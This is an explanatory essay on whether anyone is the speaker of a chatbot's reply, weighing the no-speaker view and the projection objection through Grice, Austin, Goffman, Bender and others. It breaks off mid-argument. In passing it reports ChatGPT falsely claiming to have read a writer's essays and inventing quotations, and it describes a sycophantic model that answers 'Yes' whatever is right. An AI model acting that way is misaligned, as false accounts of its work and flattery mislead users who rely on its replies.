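# Is Anyone Speaking When a Chatbot Replies? The No-Speaker View and the Projection Objection

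## What would make someone the speaker of a chatbot's reply?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. Their replies read like one side of a conversation, with an "I" who states facts, offers to do things and apologises. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether anyone is saying these things. The no-speaker view holds that nobody is, because although a reader can understand the words, nobody meant them. The projection objection adds that readers supply an intention whenever they meet fluent text, so their impression that someone is speaking is not evidence that anyone is.

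Whether chatbots are conscious is a separate question, since a conscious person can recite a sentence in a language she does not know and mean nothing by it.

### How a reply comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the steps in *Where is the Mind?*. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, some of which bring in information from earlier tokens. At the end it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Spain is", "Madrid" will have a very high probability. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred rounds.

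The first phase of training, called pre-training, teaches the network only this kind of prediction. It produces a base model, which continues documents and does not yet answer as an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports tests of a small base model, Pythia-410M, with the question "Are you conscious?" Only 62 of the 42,500 continuations contained an "I" that described itself as an AI. The text typically continued as a conversation between humans, such as a discussion of meditation or an interview with a reporter.

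*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how developers can get a rough assistant out of a base model just by formatting its input. They write the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", put the request in the user's turn, and let the model continue the Assistant's turn. The model still predicts text, but the probable continuation is now a helpful answer. Post-training then adjusts the network on such dialogues, making helpful and accurate responses more likely and harmful ones less likely.

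Finally, ordinary software passes the text to the user. A commercial product can contain a lot of this software. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists stored memories, system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), safety filters, routers and several separate model calls, all under one name and one "I".

### The sample replies

Three short replies make useful test cases:

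- "Madrid is the capital of Spain", in answer to a question.
- "I'll remind you tomorrow", to a user who has mentioned a dentist's appointment.
- "I'm sorry, I was wrong", after the user has pointed out a mistake.

The statement, the promise and the apology make different demands on a speaker. The statement is true whoever produces it, and the user can check it in an atlas. The promise needs something that will still exist tomorrow and be able to act, and a chatbot without a scheduling tool can't send a message unprompted. The apology is for a past mistake, so whoever is sorry now should be whoever made the mistake a minute ago.

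### What a sentence means and what a person means by it

Sentence meaning is what words mean by the conventions of a language, whoever produces them. Speaker meaning is what someone intends to convey with them on a particular occasion. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Mitchell Green describes an everyday case where the two differ. A neighbour says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a dog that is actually a wolfhound. She is talking about the wolfhound, even though her words describe a deerhound. Similarly, "I'll remind you tomorrow" has the same sentence meaning every time, but a tired colleague may mean by it that you should stop asking.

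Paul Grice gave the classic account of speaker meaning in *Meaning* (1957). He started from a contrast between spots that mean measles and three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles, but the rings still mean the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted. Chatbot replies are like the rings in this respect. "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" means the same on a screen as anywhere else, even though it is false.

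For meaning of the second kind, Grice proposed that a person means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. This is a communicative intention. With a statement, the effect is usually a belief. For someone to have meant the Madrid reply, then, there must be some S who produced the sentence intending:

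1. that the user come to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain;
2. that the user recognise that S intends (1);
3. that this recognition be part of the user's reason for believing it.

Grice added the later clauses after finding cases that met the earlier ones but did not count as telling. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief, but he hides that intention, so we would not say he has told the detective anything. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but this is not telling either, because the head is convincing by itself. A pair of cases about a jealous husband shows the third clause most clearly. A photograph of his wife with another man will make him suspicious even if he finds it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene will do so only if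 he thinks the person who drew it meant to inform him and was not just doodling.

Like the drawing, the Madrid reply doesn't give the user a view of Spain. But a user who knows that a chatbot is nearly always right about capitals can treat its output like a thermometer reading, and form the belief that Madrid is Spain's capital without crediting anyone with an intention. So people can learn facts from chatbots without anybody having told them those facts.

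The three clauses may seem too demanding for ordinary talk, but Grice said he did not imagine a conscious plan behind every remark. He thought such explicit intentions were rare, and that in their absence we take a person to intend what people normally convey by those words, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, go further and cite evidence that adults often converse using cruder methods than reasoning about one another's intentions. If so, a chatbot's failure to meet the clauses exactly would not settle whether it is a speaker. Nor would the presumption of a normal intention, because we use it to decide which intention to ascribe to an utterer, and with a chatbot the doubt is whether there is an utterer at all.

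### Uttering words, saying something, doing something

Besides looking at intentions, we can ask what a person does in speaking. The usual starting point is J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, which separates several acts that normally happen together. The first is uttering words, which means producing sounds or marks as belonging to a vocabulary and a grammar. A person can do this without understanding the words, for example by reading a Latin sentence aloud. Saying something in the full sense also requires using the words with a definite sense and reference, and Austin called this a locutionary act. In saying something, a person usually also performs an illocutionary act, such as warning, ordering or promising. It may be clear what "It is going to charge" means but unclear whether the speaker was giving a warning.

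Our ways of reporting speech follow these differences. Applied to the second sample reply, they give three reports of increasing strength:

- The chatbot produced the words "I'll remind you tomorrow".
- The chatbot said that it would remind me tomorrow.
- The chatbot promised to remind me tomorrow.

Hardly anyone would object to the first. The second implies that the chatbot used "I" and "tomorrow" to refer to something, and the third implies that it took on an obligation. Austin would ask of the third whether the chatbot strictly made a promise or only announced a vague intention.

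Austin distinguished all of this from the effects of speech, such as persuading or frightening someone. If the user reads the reply and decides not to set an alarm, the reply has had an effect, whether or not anyone promised anything. For Austin, the commitment that comes with a promise belongs to the act of promising, not to its consequences. So a user's disappointment the next day shows that she relied on the words, but not that anyone made her a promise.

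### A parrot, a press officer and a loudspeaker

In ordinary conversation, a speaker intends the message, is the source of the words, and answers for them, meaning that others can ask her to defend what she said, act on it or take it back. Because one person generally does all three, we call that person the speaker without distinguishing the three.

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the notion of a speaker in a similar way. His "animator" voices the words, his "author" chooses them, and his "principal" is the one whose position they establish and who is committed to them. Being the source of the words therefore covers both choosing and voicing them. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech live, the interpreter is the animator and the politician is the principal, while a speechwriter may have written the original.

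Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, found the same division at a dinner table. Ann tells friends that her husband, Don, looked at the wallpaper in his hosts' new house and asked whether they had picked it or had been forced to accept it. Although Ann is telling the story, the remark is Don's and he has to answer for it. He is sitting next to her, and later protests that he said it "so innocuously".

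A parrot that has learned to say "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from the radio supplies only a voice. It did not compose the sentence, it is not trying to influence what anyone believes about Spain, and nobody would ask it for a correction if the capital changed. Austin would not even grant that the parrot had uttered words, since he said that a monkey that makes a noise just like "go" has not done so.

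A press officer reading out a prepared statement understands it and wants the journalists to understand it too, but colleagues wrote it and the minister is responsible for the policy. Her position changes when she answers questions in her own words. Williams and Bayne, following an argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, treat someone who merely reads a script as a conduit for another person's assertion. A representative with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer believes, and can be blamed if she gets that wrong.

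When the recorded announcement "Please mind the gap" plays, nobody on the platform means anything by it. The railway company chose the message long before, an actor recorded it, and the company is responsible for it. Grice noticed something similar about traffic lights. It sounds odd to say that somebody meant, by this particular change to red, that the traffic was to stop, yet there still seems to be some reference to somebody's intentions.

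A chatbot's reply does not match any of these cases. A person chose the wording of the announcement in advance, but a chatbot's output comes from an algorithm with no direct human involvement, as Williams and Bayne point out. No engineer picked "I'm sorry, I was wrong" for this user on this afternoon. The source of the words is the network's computation together with the random draw of tokens. The dispute is over the other two conditions, and a candidate might meet one without the other. A company could have to answer for a reply that nobody there intended. A system might also have something like an intention but not care how others assess its contributions, as Piwek (2024) requires of a speaker in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*

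### The candidates

There are three main answers to the question of who, if anyone, is speaking:

- **The assistant character:** the speaker is the consistent "I" that post-training teaches the model to write as.
- **The network:** the speaker is the trained model that computes the words, or some running copy of it.
- **No one:** the reply has causes and readers but no speaker.

Marks and colleagues stress that the first two candidates are different kinds of thing. The character relates to the network roughly as a person in a story relates to the story's author, and they think it makes sense to talk about the character's beliefs and goals even where ascribing any to the network would be risky. Keeling and Street (2026) go further in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, arguing that it is at least plausible that characters exist, have beliefs, desires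 and intentions, and arise in the exchange between user and model.

"The network" needs narrowing down, because one model takes part in many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin compare several options, including the model in the abstract, the hardware running it, and the model as it runs in a single conversation. The hardware is an awkward choice, since a data centre in New York may process one message and another in Texas the next. The apology would then come from a machine that had not made the mistake. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a virtual entity tied to the thread of the conversation. Most of these writers are trying to identify a mind rather than a speaker, but the two questions overlap because a communicative intention has to belong to something.

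The use of "I" in a reply does not settle which answer is right. Goffman observed that the "I" in a sentence is a figure in what the sentence describes, and need not be the one producing it. *Who Put the I in AI?* supports this for base models, reporting that 74 per cent of 765 passages in which an "I" described itself as an AI came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot.

The third answer is also weaker than it may sound. "No one is speaking" does not entail "the words have no meaning", and Green argues that some well-known criticism of language models wrongly infers the second from the first. If dust happened to settle in the shape of a sentence, he says, there would be no words there, because grammar had no part in producing the pattern. A language model's output does depend on grammar, and for Green that is enough to make it real words with their usual sentence meaning, regardless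 of what, if anything, the machine intends. A defender of the no-speaker view can accept this and agree that the Madrid reply is a true English sentence, while denying only that anybody told the user so.

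## Why do some say that no one is speaking?

The usual case for the no-speaker view builds on Grice's account, in which meaning something takes a communicative intention. Applied to the Madrid reply, it has four premises:

1. Someone is speaking only if someone produced the reply with a communicative intention.
2. The network that produced the reply learned only to predict text.
3. Learning to predict text does not give a system communicative intentions.
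4. No human being had a communicative intention for this particular reply.

If all four are true, no one is speaking. Some philosophers reach a stronger conclusion by adding a fifth premise:

5. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions.

Given that premise, the reply is not even a true sentence about Spain. The premises come from different writers, and several writers accept one but reject another.

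### Meaning as a link to intentions

Premises 2 and 3 owe a lot to two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, were answering claims that models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood language (NLU stands for natural language understanding). By a language model they mean any system whose only training is predicting strings of text, which makes their subject the base model. They define meaning as a relation:

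M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can be used to evoke. "It's cold in here" might be paired with the intent of getting a window closed, and also with the intent of complaining about the landlord. Understanding an utterance means working out the right i from e.

A separate relation for sentence meaning, C ⊆ E × S, pairs an expression with its conventional meaning s. Conversation uses both relations. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits that intent. The listener recovers s from the words, then uses what she knows about the situation and the speaker to guess i. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener can tell from the words only that the request involves a French emperor. She has to infer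 that she should put a hand inside her coat.

Bender and Koller claim that a system trained purely on form can learn neither M nor C. Form is whatever we can observe of language, such as ink marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. The text contains neither intents nor the things that sentences have to connect with to be true or false. So the training data contains only the first member of each pair, and they argue that the system has nothing to learn the second from. More text would not help, because it would also contain only form.

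### The octopus

They illustrate this with a story. A and B, two English speakers, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see either island, but he is good at finding statistical patterns, and over time he learns to predict accurately how B will answer A. He also notices that certain words occur in similar contexts, but he still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

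Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself, pretending to be B. He may manage small talk about daily life, because those messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Answering requires matching words to things and reasoning about them, and O has nothing useful to offer. If A survived, she would realize that she wasn't talking to B.

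The catapult message bears most directly on whether anyone is speaking. Bender and Koller say that A alone gives it meaning, because she assumes that its writer has a communicative intent, as people who write English usually do.

In the story, though, O has intentions. He wants company, and he wants A to believe that B is still there. He hides that second intention, like Grice's man with the handkerchief, so he isn't telling A anything by it, and he has no intentions about catapults. Because the story is about whether an agent with aims can learn what words mean, it can't show that a language model has no aims. It does suggest an indirect reason to deny that a model has communicative intentions, since someone who has no idea what "coconut" refers to can hardly intend to say something about coconuts. But that reason no longer applies if the model can learn what the words refer to in some other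 way.

Bender and Koller allow that some kinds of training data might teach a model meaning. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They agree that this would be ridiculously unfair, which is their point, because the training data doesn't show what running a program does. Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to recognise unit tests could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them, but they counted this as partial grounding, and so as more than form. They also exempted training on datasets that spell out how the meanings of two texts are related. Premise 2 is therefore easiest to defend for base models, and post-training gives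 critics an obvious reason to challenge it.

### "Not grounded in communicative intent"

The octopus paper is mostly about understanding. A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made a direct claim about how language models produce text. They wrote that the text is "not grounded in communicative intent", or in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They said it couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do that either. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms using probabilities of how they combine, without reference to meaning, and called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means involving chance).

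The point about training data is correct about base models if it means that, during pre-training, the network never had something to get across to a listener and found out whether it had succeeded. People wrote much of the training text to share thoughts with someone, for example in letters and forum answers, but the network received only the text. But the point is about how the network learned, so the argument still needs a step to its conclusion about what the network has afterwards. The remark that the machine lacks the ability doesn't supply that step, because it nearly restates the conclusion.

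In a footnote, Bender, Gebru and colleagues discuss systems that steer a model towards a certain topic or style. They say that this control is not communicative intent, and that one clear way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system or the organisation behind it is accountable for the truth of the output. This tests who is accountable for the words rather than who intended something by them.

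Bender's later wording is more graded. Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, says that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity for communicative intent" and that some language systems have none. She works through a series of cases:

- A no-parking sign has no intent, though it represents the intent of some person or group.
- A calculator can answer different questions, but is probably still best understood as representing people's intent to provide correct answers.
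- A simple flight-booking program of the kind built around 1990 has the intent of finding out what flight the customer wants, and of giving information about matching flights.
- ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, perhaps has the intent of producing engaging text on the right topic. Bender considers this tenuous and too far removed from what the sentences conventionally mean.
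- For chatbots with no control over specific content, she suggests engagement without commitment to the content, or providing a plausible continuation.

Although ChatGPT is far more fluent, the booking program gets more credit because its aim fits its words. It asks for the departure city because it needs a city's name to search its database. Bender's argument therefore doesn't require that chatbots have no aims, only that any aims they have are unrelated to what their sentences mean. This is easier to defend than claiming that they have none, since it could still be true if chatbots turned out to pursue goals.

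Bender still makes the argument from training. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture from February, Bender (2026) again says that the only input to language models is form. In May 2026 she restated her position, saying that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis, and that models trained on images and text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding in a very thin way.

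The second point fits what Bender and Koller had written. One of their thought experiments involved a model with a lot of text and many photographs, but no connection between the two. Captioned photographs provide that connection, so a model trained on them could learn something about which things "dog" applies to. This concession is about understanding and doesn't affect premise 3, because being able to pick out a dog is different from wanting to tell someone about it.

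If "stochastic parrot" only describes how the text is produced, no achievement by a language model could refute it, but it also doesn't establish that intentions are missing. The original wording, however, includes "without any reference to meaning", which seems to be a claim about what happens inside the network, and researchers can investigate that. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum essay, argues that the critique is refuted on some interpretations and valid on others, and that nobody defined it clearly.

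### The claim that the words mean nothing

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that outputs need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meanings, which is premise 5 above, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that Sita has said something false. If so, the meaning of "bat" depended on her intention, even though her hearers had every reason to think she meant the sports equipment. Words like "tall" also depend on the speaker's intention. If Malik is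 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

"Madrid is the capital of Spain" has no obvious ambiguity of this sort, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. Letters and sounds have meaning only through linguistic conventions, and because conventions vary, something has to settle which ones apply on a given occasion. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's intention settles which English she is speaking. She can't mean whatever she likes, because she needs some reason to think her audience can follow her. But without any intention, they think, nothing ties the string of letters to one set of conventions rather than another.

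This may seem to ask too much of ordinary speakers, since children can talk without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes can be implicit, showing up in behaviour even if the person can't put them into words. Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in a system of concepts that correspond to English expressions. Her implicit intention to communicate that a mammal is stuck in the window consists in her saying what she does because she thinks one is stuck there. This requirement is much weaker than Grice's because it includes nothing about the hearer recognising her intention.

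### Do language models have even implicit intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that no one is speaking when a chatbot replies, and several of their reasons concern how the models process text. One is that tokens are often word fragments chosen because they are frequent, so dividing text into tokens loses information about which units carry meaning. But people face a similar difficulty with speech, which reaches them as a continuous stream. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) gives the example of "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it", which can sound alike. Listeners have to infer where words begin and end, and a language model may similarly be able to recover words from fragments.

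Another reason some give is that a model starts with the same vector, or list of numbers, for "bat" whether the text is about mammals or baseball. But the vectors differ once the network takes the context into account. As Stone and Stojnić explain, training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby. This answers the objection that the model can't distinguish a word's senses, though it doesn't show that the model intends any of them.

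Hattiangadi and Schoubye also note that the same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, and they say it has no way of knowing which kind of data its vectors represent. This is a good reason not to credit the general design with beliefs about Spain, but a weaker reason to deny such beliefs to a particular network already trained on text.

Their comparison of how people and models answer questions is more persuasive. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is near the station. She gives her answer because she believes it. A model's reply comes from random draws among likely tokens. Sita also chooses among wordings, but they all express the same belief. Repeated draws from a model can produce answers that contradict each other.

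This suggests a test for something like a belief behind a reply. If there is one, the model's answers to a repeated question should agree in content even when they differ in wording. Answers to "What is the capital of Spain?" will nearly always agree, but answers to an obscure question may not. Some of a model's replies may have a stable state of this kind behind them while others do not.

Stone and Stojnić discuss an exchange that shows what a reply with no such state behind it looks like. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked whether it was really reading them. It replied that it was reading "every word" and gave quotations that were not in her work. The system had not retrieved the texts, so its claim did not come from a belief based on having read them. A person could lie in the same words, but a liar knows what she wants her listener to think,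 and the exchange doesn't show whether anything in ChatGPT served the same function.

### Which premises the critics reject

Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute about meaning to three claims that can't all be true. The claims are that chatbot output is meaningful, that it can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions, and that chatbots don't have such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first.

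In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject premise 3, holding that sophisticated language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They object to starting from low-level computational details, a mistake they call the "Just an X" fallacy. Stone and Stojnić reply that it is still unclear what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one.

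Stone and Stojnić themselves reject premise 5, because they think linguistic convention and the history of words are enough for meaning. They largely accept premise 3, even for systems that have been through post-training. Part of that training uses a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies based on human ratings. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey one particular proposition, and it might just favour certain words. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it's P. A flattering system might begin its answer with "Yes" in either case, giving "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. The scores also reflect what raters tend to prefer, not what the current user believes. Stone and Stojnić find it hard to see how such scores could require replies to influence a user through her recognition of an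 intention, as Grice's account demands.

Mandelkern and Linzen, whose work Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss at length, also reject premise 5. They think a word can refer because of its history of use in a community. If this requires a lightweight intention to belong to the community, they see no clear argument for or against language models having one.

The remaining premises are also disputed. Someone who thinks that taking on commitments is enough to make a speaker will reject premise 1, and someone who credits chatbot replies to the company or the user will reject premise 4. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. Premise 5 involves such a disagreement, since no experiment on a chatbot could settle whether words need intentions. Premise 3, by contrast, is about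 what a certain kind of training produces.

### Does the training settle the matter?

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that when we put a question to a language model, we are really asking how a fragment of text might go on, according to its model of the statistics of human language. The paper makes the same claim about fine-tuned models. On this view, "What is the capital of Spain?" is a request for likely next words, and "Madrid" is a correct response to that request even though nobody has told us anything about Spain.

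Several philosophers think this conclusion doesn't follow from the model's task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a "Redescription Fallacy", the mistake of arguing that a system can't have some capacity because it merely performs statistical calculations or predicts the next token. Facts about a model's design, size, data and training objective often can't settle whether it has a capacity, so experiments on the trained model are needed. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) accepts that engineers build and train these models using next-token prediction, but denies that the models are only predictors.

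Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, distinguish two arguments from a model's history. One is that the history rules out a mental state, and the other is only that it makes the mental state unnecessary as an explanation. They place the 2021 passage in the first group. They read it as claiming that a system could learn to write coherent text either by predicting words or by living among speakers whose intentions it has to work out, and that only the second history leads to understanding. An argument of this kind needs a reason why the required capacity can't develop in any other way, and the 2021 passage doesn't give one.

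The other, more modest version says that training explains the reply, so we need not suppose an intention. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually compete, because predicting varied text includes many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic problem as well as a prediction problem. They also object that "it predicts the next token" fits any output, so it gives us no idea what a model will be able to do.

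They do think the explanations plausibly compete when a model reports conscious experiences, because the training data contains so many human reports to imitate. Some evidence for intentions is open to the same objection. If a reply includes "I just want you to understand", the fact that many people have written those words is enough to explain it. The evidence would be harder to dismiss if a system noticed that a user had misunderstood and kept changing its explanation until she understood. Imitation might still account for that, but we would have to look at how the system did it.

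So premise 3 doesn't follow from the training objective and needs evidence about what training has produced. The opposite claim, that a language model has communicative intentions, also needs such evidence, because it isn't enough that training a model to predict text might have produced them.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs, desires and intentions in a model's internal representations and in its dispositions to act. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, on which an implicit intention consists in a thought's explaining what someone says, allows a similar test. We can ask whether a network has an internal state that represents Madrid as Spain's capital, and whether altering that state changes the reply. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that researchers have methods for identifying and intervening on representations in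 trained models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still argue that such a state is only about tokens, in which case the disagreement would be about grounding. A positive result would also satisfy their definition without satisfying Grice's, because it would not show whether the model intends the user to recognise its intention.

Most of the evidence concerns other people's intentions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argued that models trained on next-word prediction sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested something similar with a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier. Someone who shares a finished project, for instance, may want recognition or an evaluation. The probe could distinguish these cases from the internal states of six models in four families,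 and it also worked on base models.

This counts against the 2021 statement that language models have no model of the reader's state of mind, at least if "reader" includes the user who wrote the message. It also challenges Bender and Koller, who defined understanding as getting from an expression to the intent behind it, because Kwon's base models had apparently learned to do a little of that. But a model could recognise what somebody else wants without wanting to tell her anything. Three of the six models didn't act on the sender's intent by default, even though the probe could detect it, so a model can represent an intention without that intention guiding what it writes.

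### What success in mathematics changes

In 2019 Bender and Koller had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals". Four of the five results gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and one gave none. They said the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. When asked what to do about a bear, GPT-2 gave suggestions that included punching it with a stick and running to the store.

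AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, in some cases with proofs that a computer has checked. Bender and Koller could point out that these systems are not pure language models, and that feedback from a proof checker, like feedback from a unit test, goes beyond form. Their claim would then hold as literally stated, but the octopus would still be a poor picture of current systems, because O could only repeat B's past replies to similar messages, and repeating an old answer can't produce a new proof.

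None of this shows that a chatbot has communicative intentions. A proof can be correct even if no one means to tell us anything by it, just as a calculator can get a sum right without intending to inform us.

Success in mathematics may still affect premise 3 indirectly. Stone and Stojnić use an account on which forming an intention means committing to a course of action and then considering only what fits it. They doubt that chatbots do this. But finding a long proof seems to require settling on a strategy and working through its parts, which makes it less plausible that systems that find such proofs have no aims at all. Still, a system could aim to find a proof without speaking to anyone, as a mathematician can when she works alone in her notebook.

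## What does the projection objection prove?

A user who knows nothing about how developers train a network may still think she has evidence that someone is speaking, because the replies strike her that way. "I'm sorry, I was wrong" reads like an apology from somebody. According to the projection objection, this impression comes from her own habits of reading. In the lecture *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) says that skilled language users can't help making sense of the text they encounter, and that they do so "by imagining a mind behind the text". Bender, Gebru and colleagues had explained this habit in 2021. To understand what people say, we rely on an idea of who they are and what knowledge we share with them, and we build a partial model of this sort even for a writer we have never met.

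### The form of the argument

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. As Srinivasan (2015) explains in *Genealogy of Belief*, a set of class notes, it starts from a premise about what caused our beliefs on some subject and ends with a negative conclusion about how well supported they are. One of her examples is the attempt to debunk belief in God by giving an evolutionary explanation of it. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same move in debates about morality, colour and free will. Applied to chatbots, the argument has four steps:

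1. People who read fluent text get the impression of a speaker, whether or not there is one.
2. A chatbot would produce fluent text whether or not anyone was speaking.
3. So people who read a chatbot's replies would get the impression of a speaker in either case.
4. An impression that we would have in either case is no evidence of a speaker.

Step 2 is easy to overlook because the objection seems to be only about readers. If people automatically think of fire when they see smoke, their impression is still good evidence of a fire, because there is seldom smoke without one. Similarly, the habit of assuming a speaker did little harm while nearly all fluent text came from people. It becomes a problem only if a machine can write the same text with no one speaking, which is a claim about machines. A philosopher who thinks that nothing could write so well without beliefs and aims will reject that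 claim.

The objection's name can also mislead. Projection means supplying an intention that the source doesn't have, so calling the impression a projection already assumes that no one is speaking. The argument needs only the weaker claim that readers supply an intention automatically. They also do this when they read a letter from a friend, who does have an intention.

### The poem on the beach and the ant's drawing

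In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking along a beach when a wave leaves a poem by Wordsworth in the sand. The walker might decide that a spirit of the sea wrote it, or that the marks are a very unlikely accident. Knapp and Michaels think that if he takes them for an accident, he will no longer see them as words, only as marks that resemble words. Their view rests on the thesis that what a text means is identical to what its author meant. Michaels later explained in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition* that to see the marks as a poem is already to see them as written by someone who knew English and had the concept of a line of verse.

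So Knapp and Michaels conclude that reading always involves taking a text to have an author, and that if there was no author, there was nothing to read. They don't conclude that readers are bad at detecting authors. They used computer-generated text as an example themselves, as *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) points out. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, takes their position to imply that we are deluded if we think ChatGPT's output means something. But that follows only if ChatGPT has no intentions, and a story about waves can't establish whether it does.

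The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a similar case a year earlier, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An ant crawling across sand traces a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam concluded that the ant has not depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to draw him, and resemblance alone does not make one thing represent another. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the case to language. Ants at a picnic form a pattern that resembles "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend sends the same sentence in a text message. The friend has said something false, since Gödel proved this, but the ants haven't said anything. We could interpret their pattern, much as people have read omens in the flight of an eagle, but the meaning would come from us.

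By stipulation, nobody wrote or drew anything in either story, so the stories show that the impression of an author can be mistaken. But step 3 requires the impression to be just as likely without a speaker as with one, and a single freak accident can't establish that.

A chatbot also differs from the wave and the ant because its text responds to the reader. If the walker asked the sea who wrote the poem, the next wave would not leave an answer in the sand. But a user who has just learned from a chatbot that Madrid is the capital of Spain can ask "and Portugal?", get "Lisbon", and then ask how far apart the two cities are. Coincidence can't explain thousands of fitting replies, so anyone who denies that there is a speaker needs another explanation, and training is the obvious candidate.

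In *Against Confusion*, a reply to Knapp and Michaels, the AI researcher Hobbs (1988) compares two kinds of program. One kind strings together random English words. It may produce something close to poetry, but Hobbs thinks reading it is a kind of play, like seeing a dog in a cloud. If it printed "Ronald Reagan is a communist", nobody would come to believe that he was. The other kind plans its utterances by breaking a goal into smaller goals. If such a program is telling us how to fix an appliance, we had better act on its words, and Hobbs thinks one can reasonably argue that it has intentions. A chatbot's replies fit what the user asks, so we can't treat them like the random words, but that doesn't show that the chatbot plans them.

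Responsiveness alone did not persuade Putnam. He also imagined a machine that converses well but has no sense organs, and thought its talk of apples was no more about apples than the ant's line was about Churchill. He objected that nothing connected the machine's words to the world, which is a separate issue from how readers react to them.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the objection more exact. Let S be the claim that someone is speaking, and let E be a piece of evidence:

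P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not-S) × P(not-S)]

P(S) is the prior, the probability we give S before considering the evidence. P(E | S) is how probable the evidence would be if someone were speaking, and P(E | not-S) is how probable it would be if no one were. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

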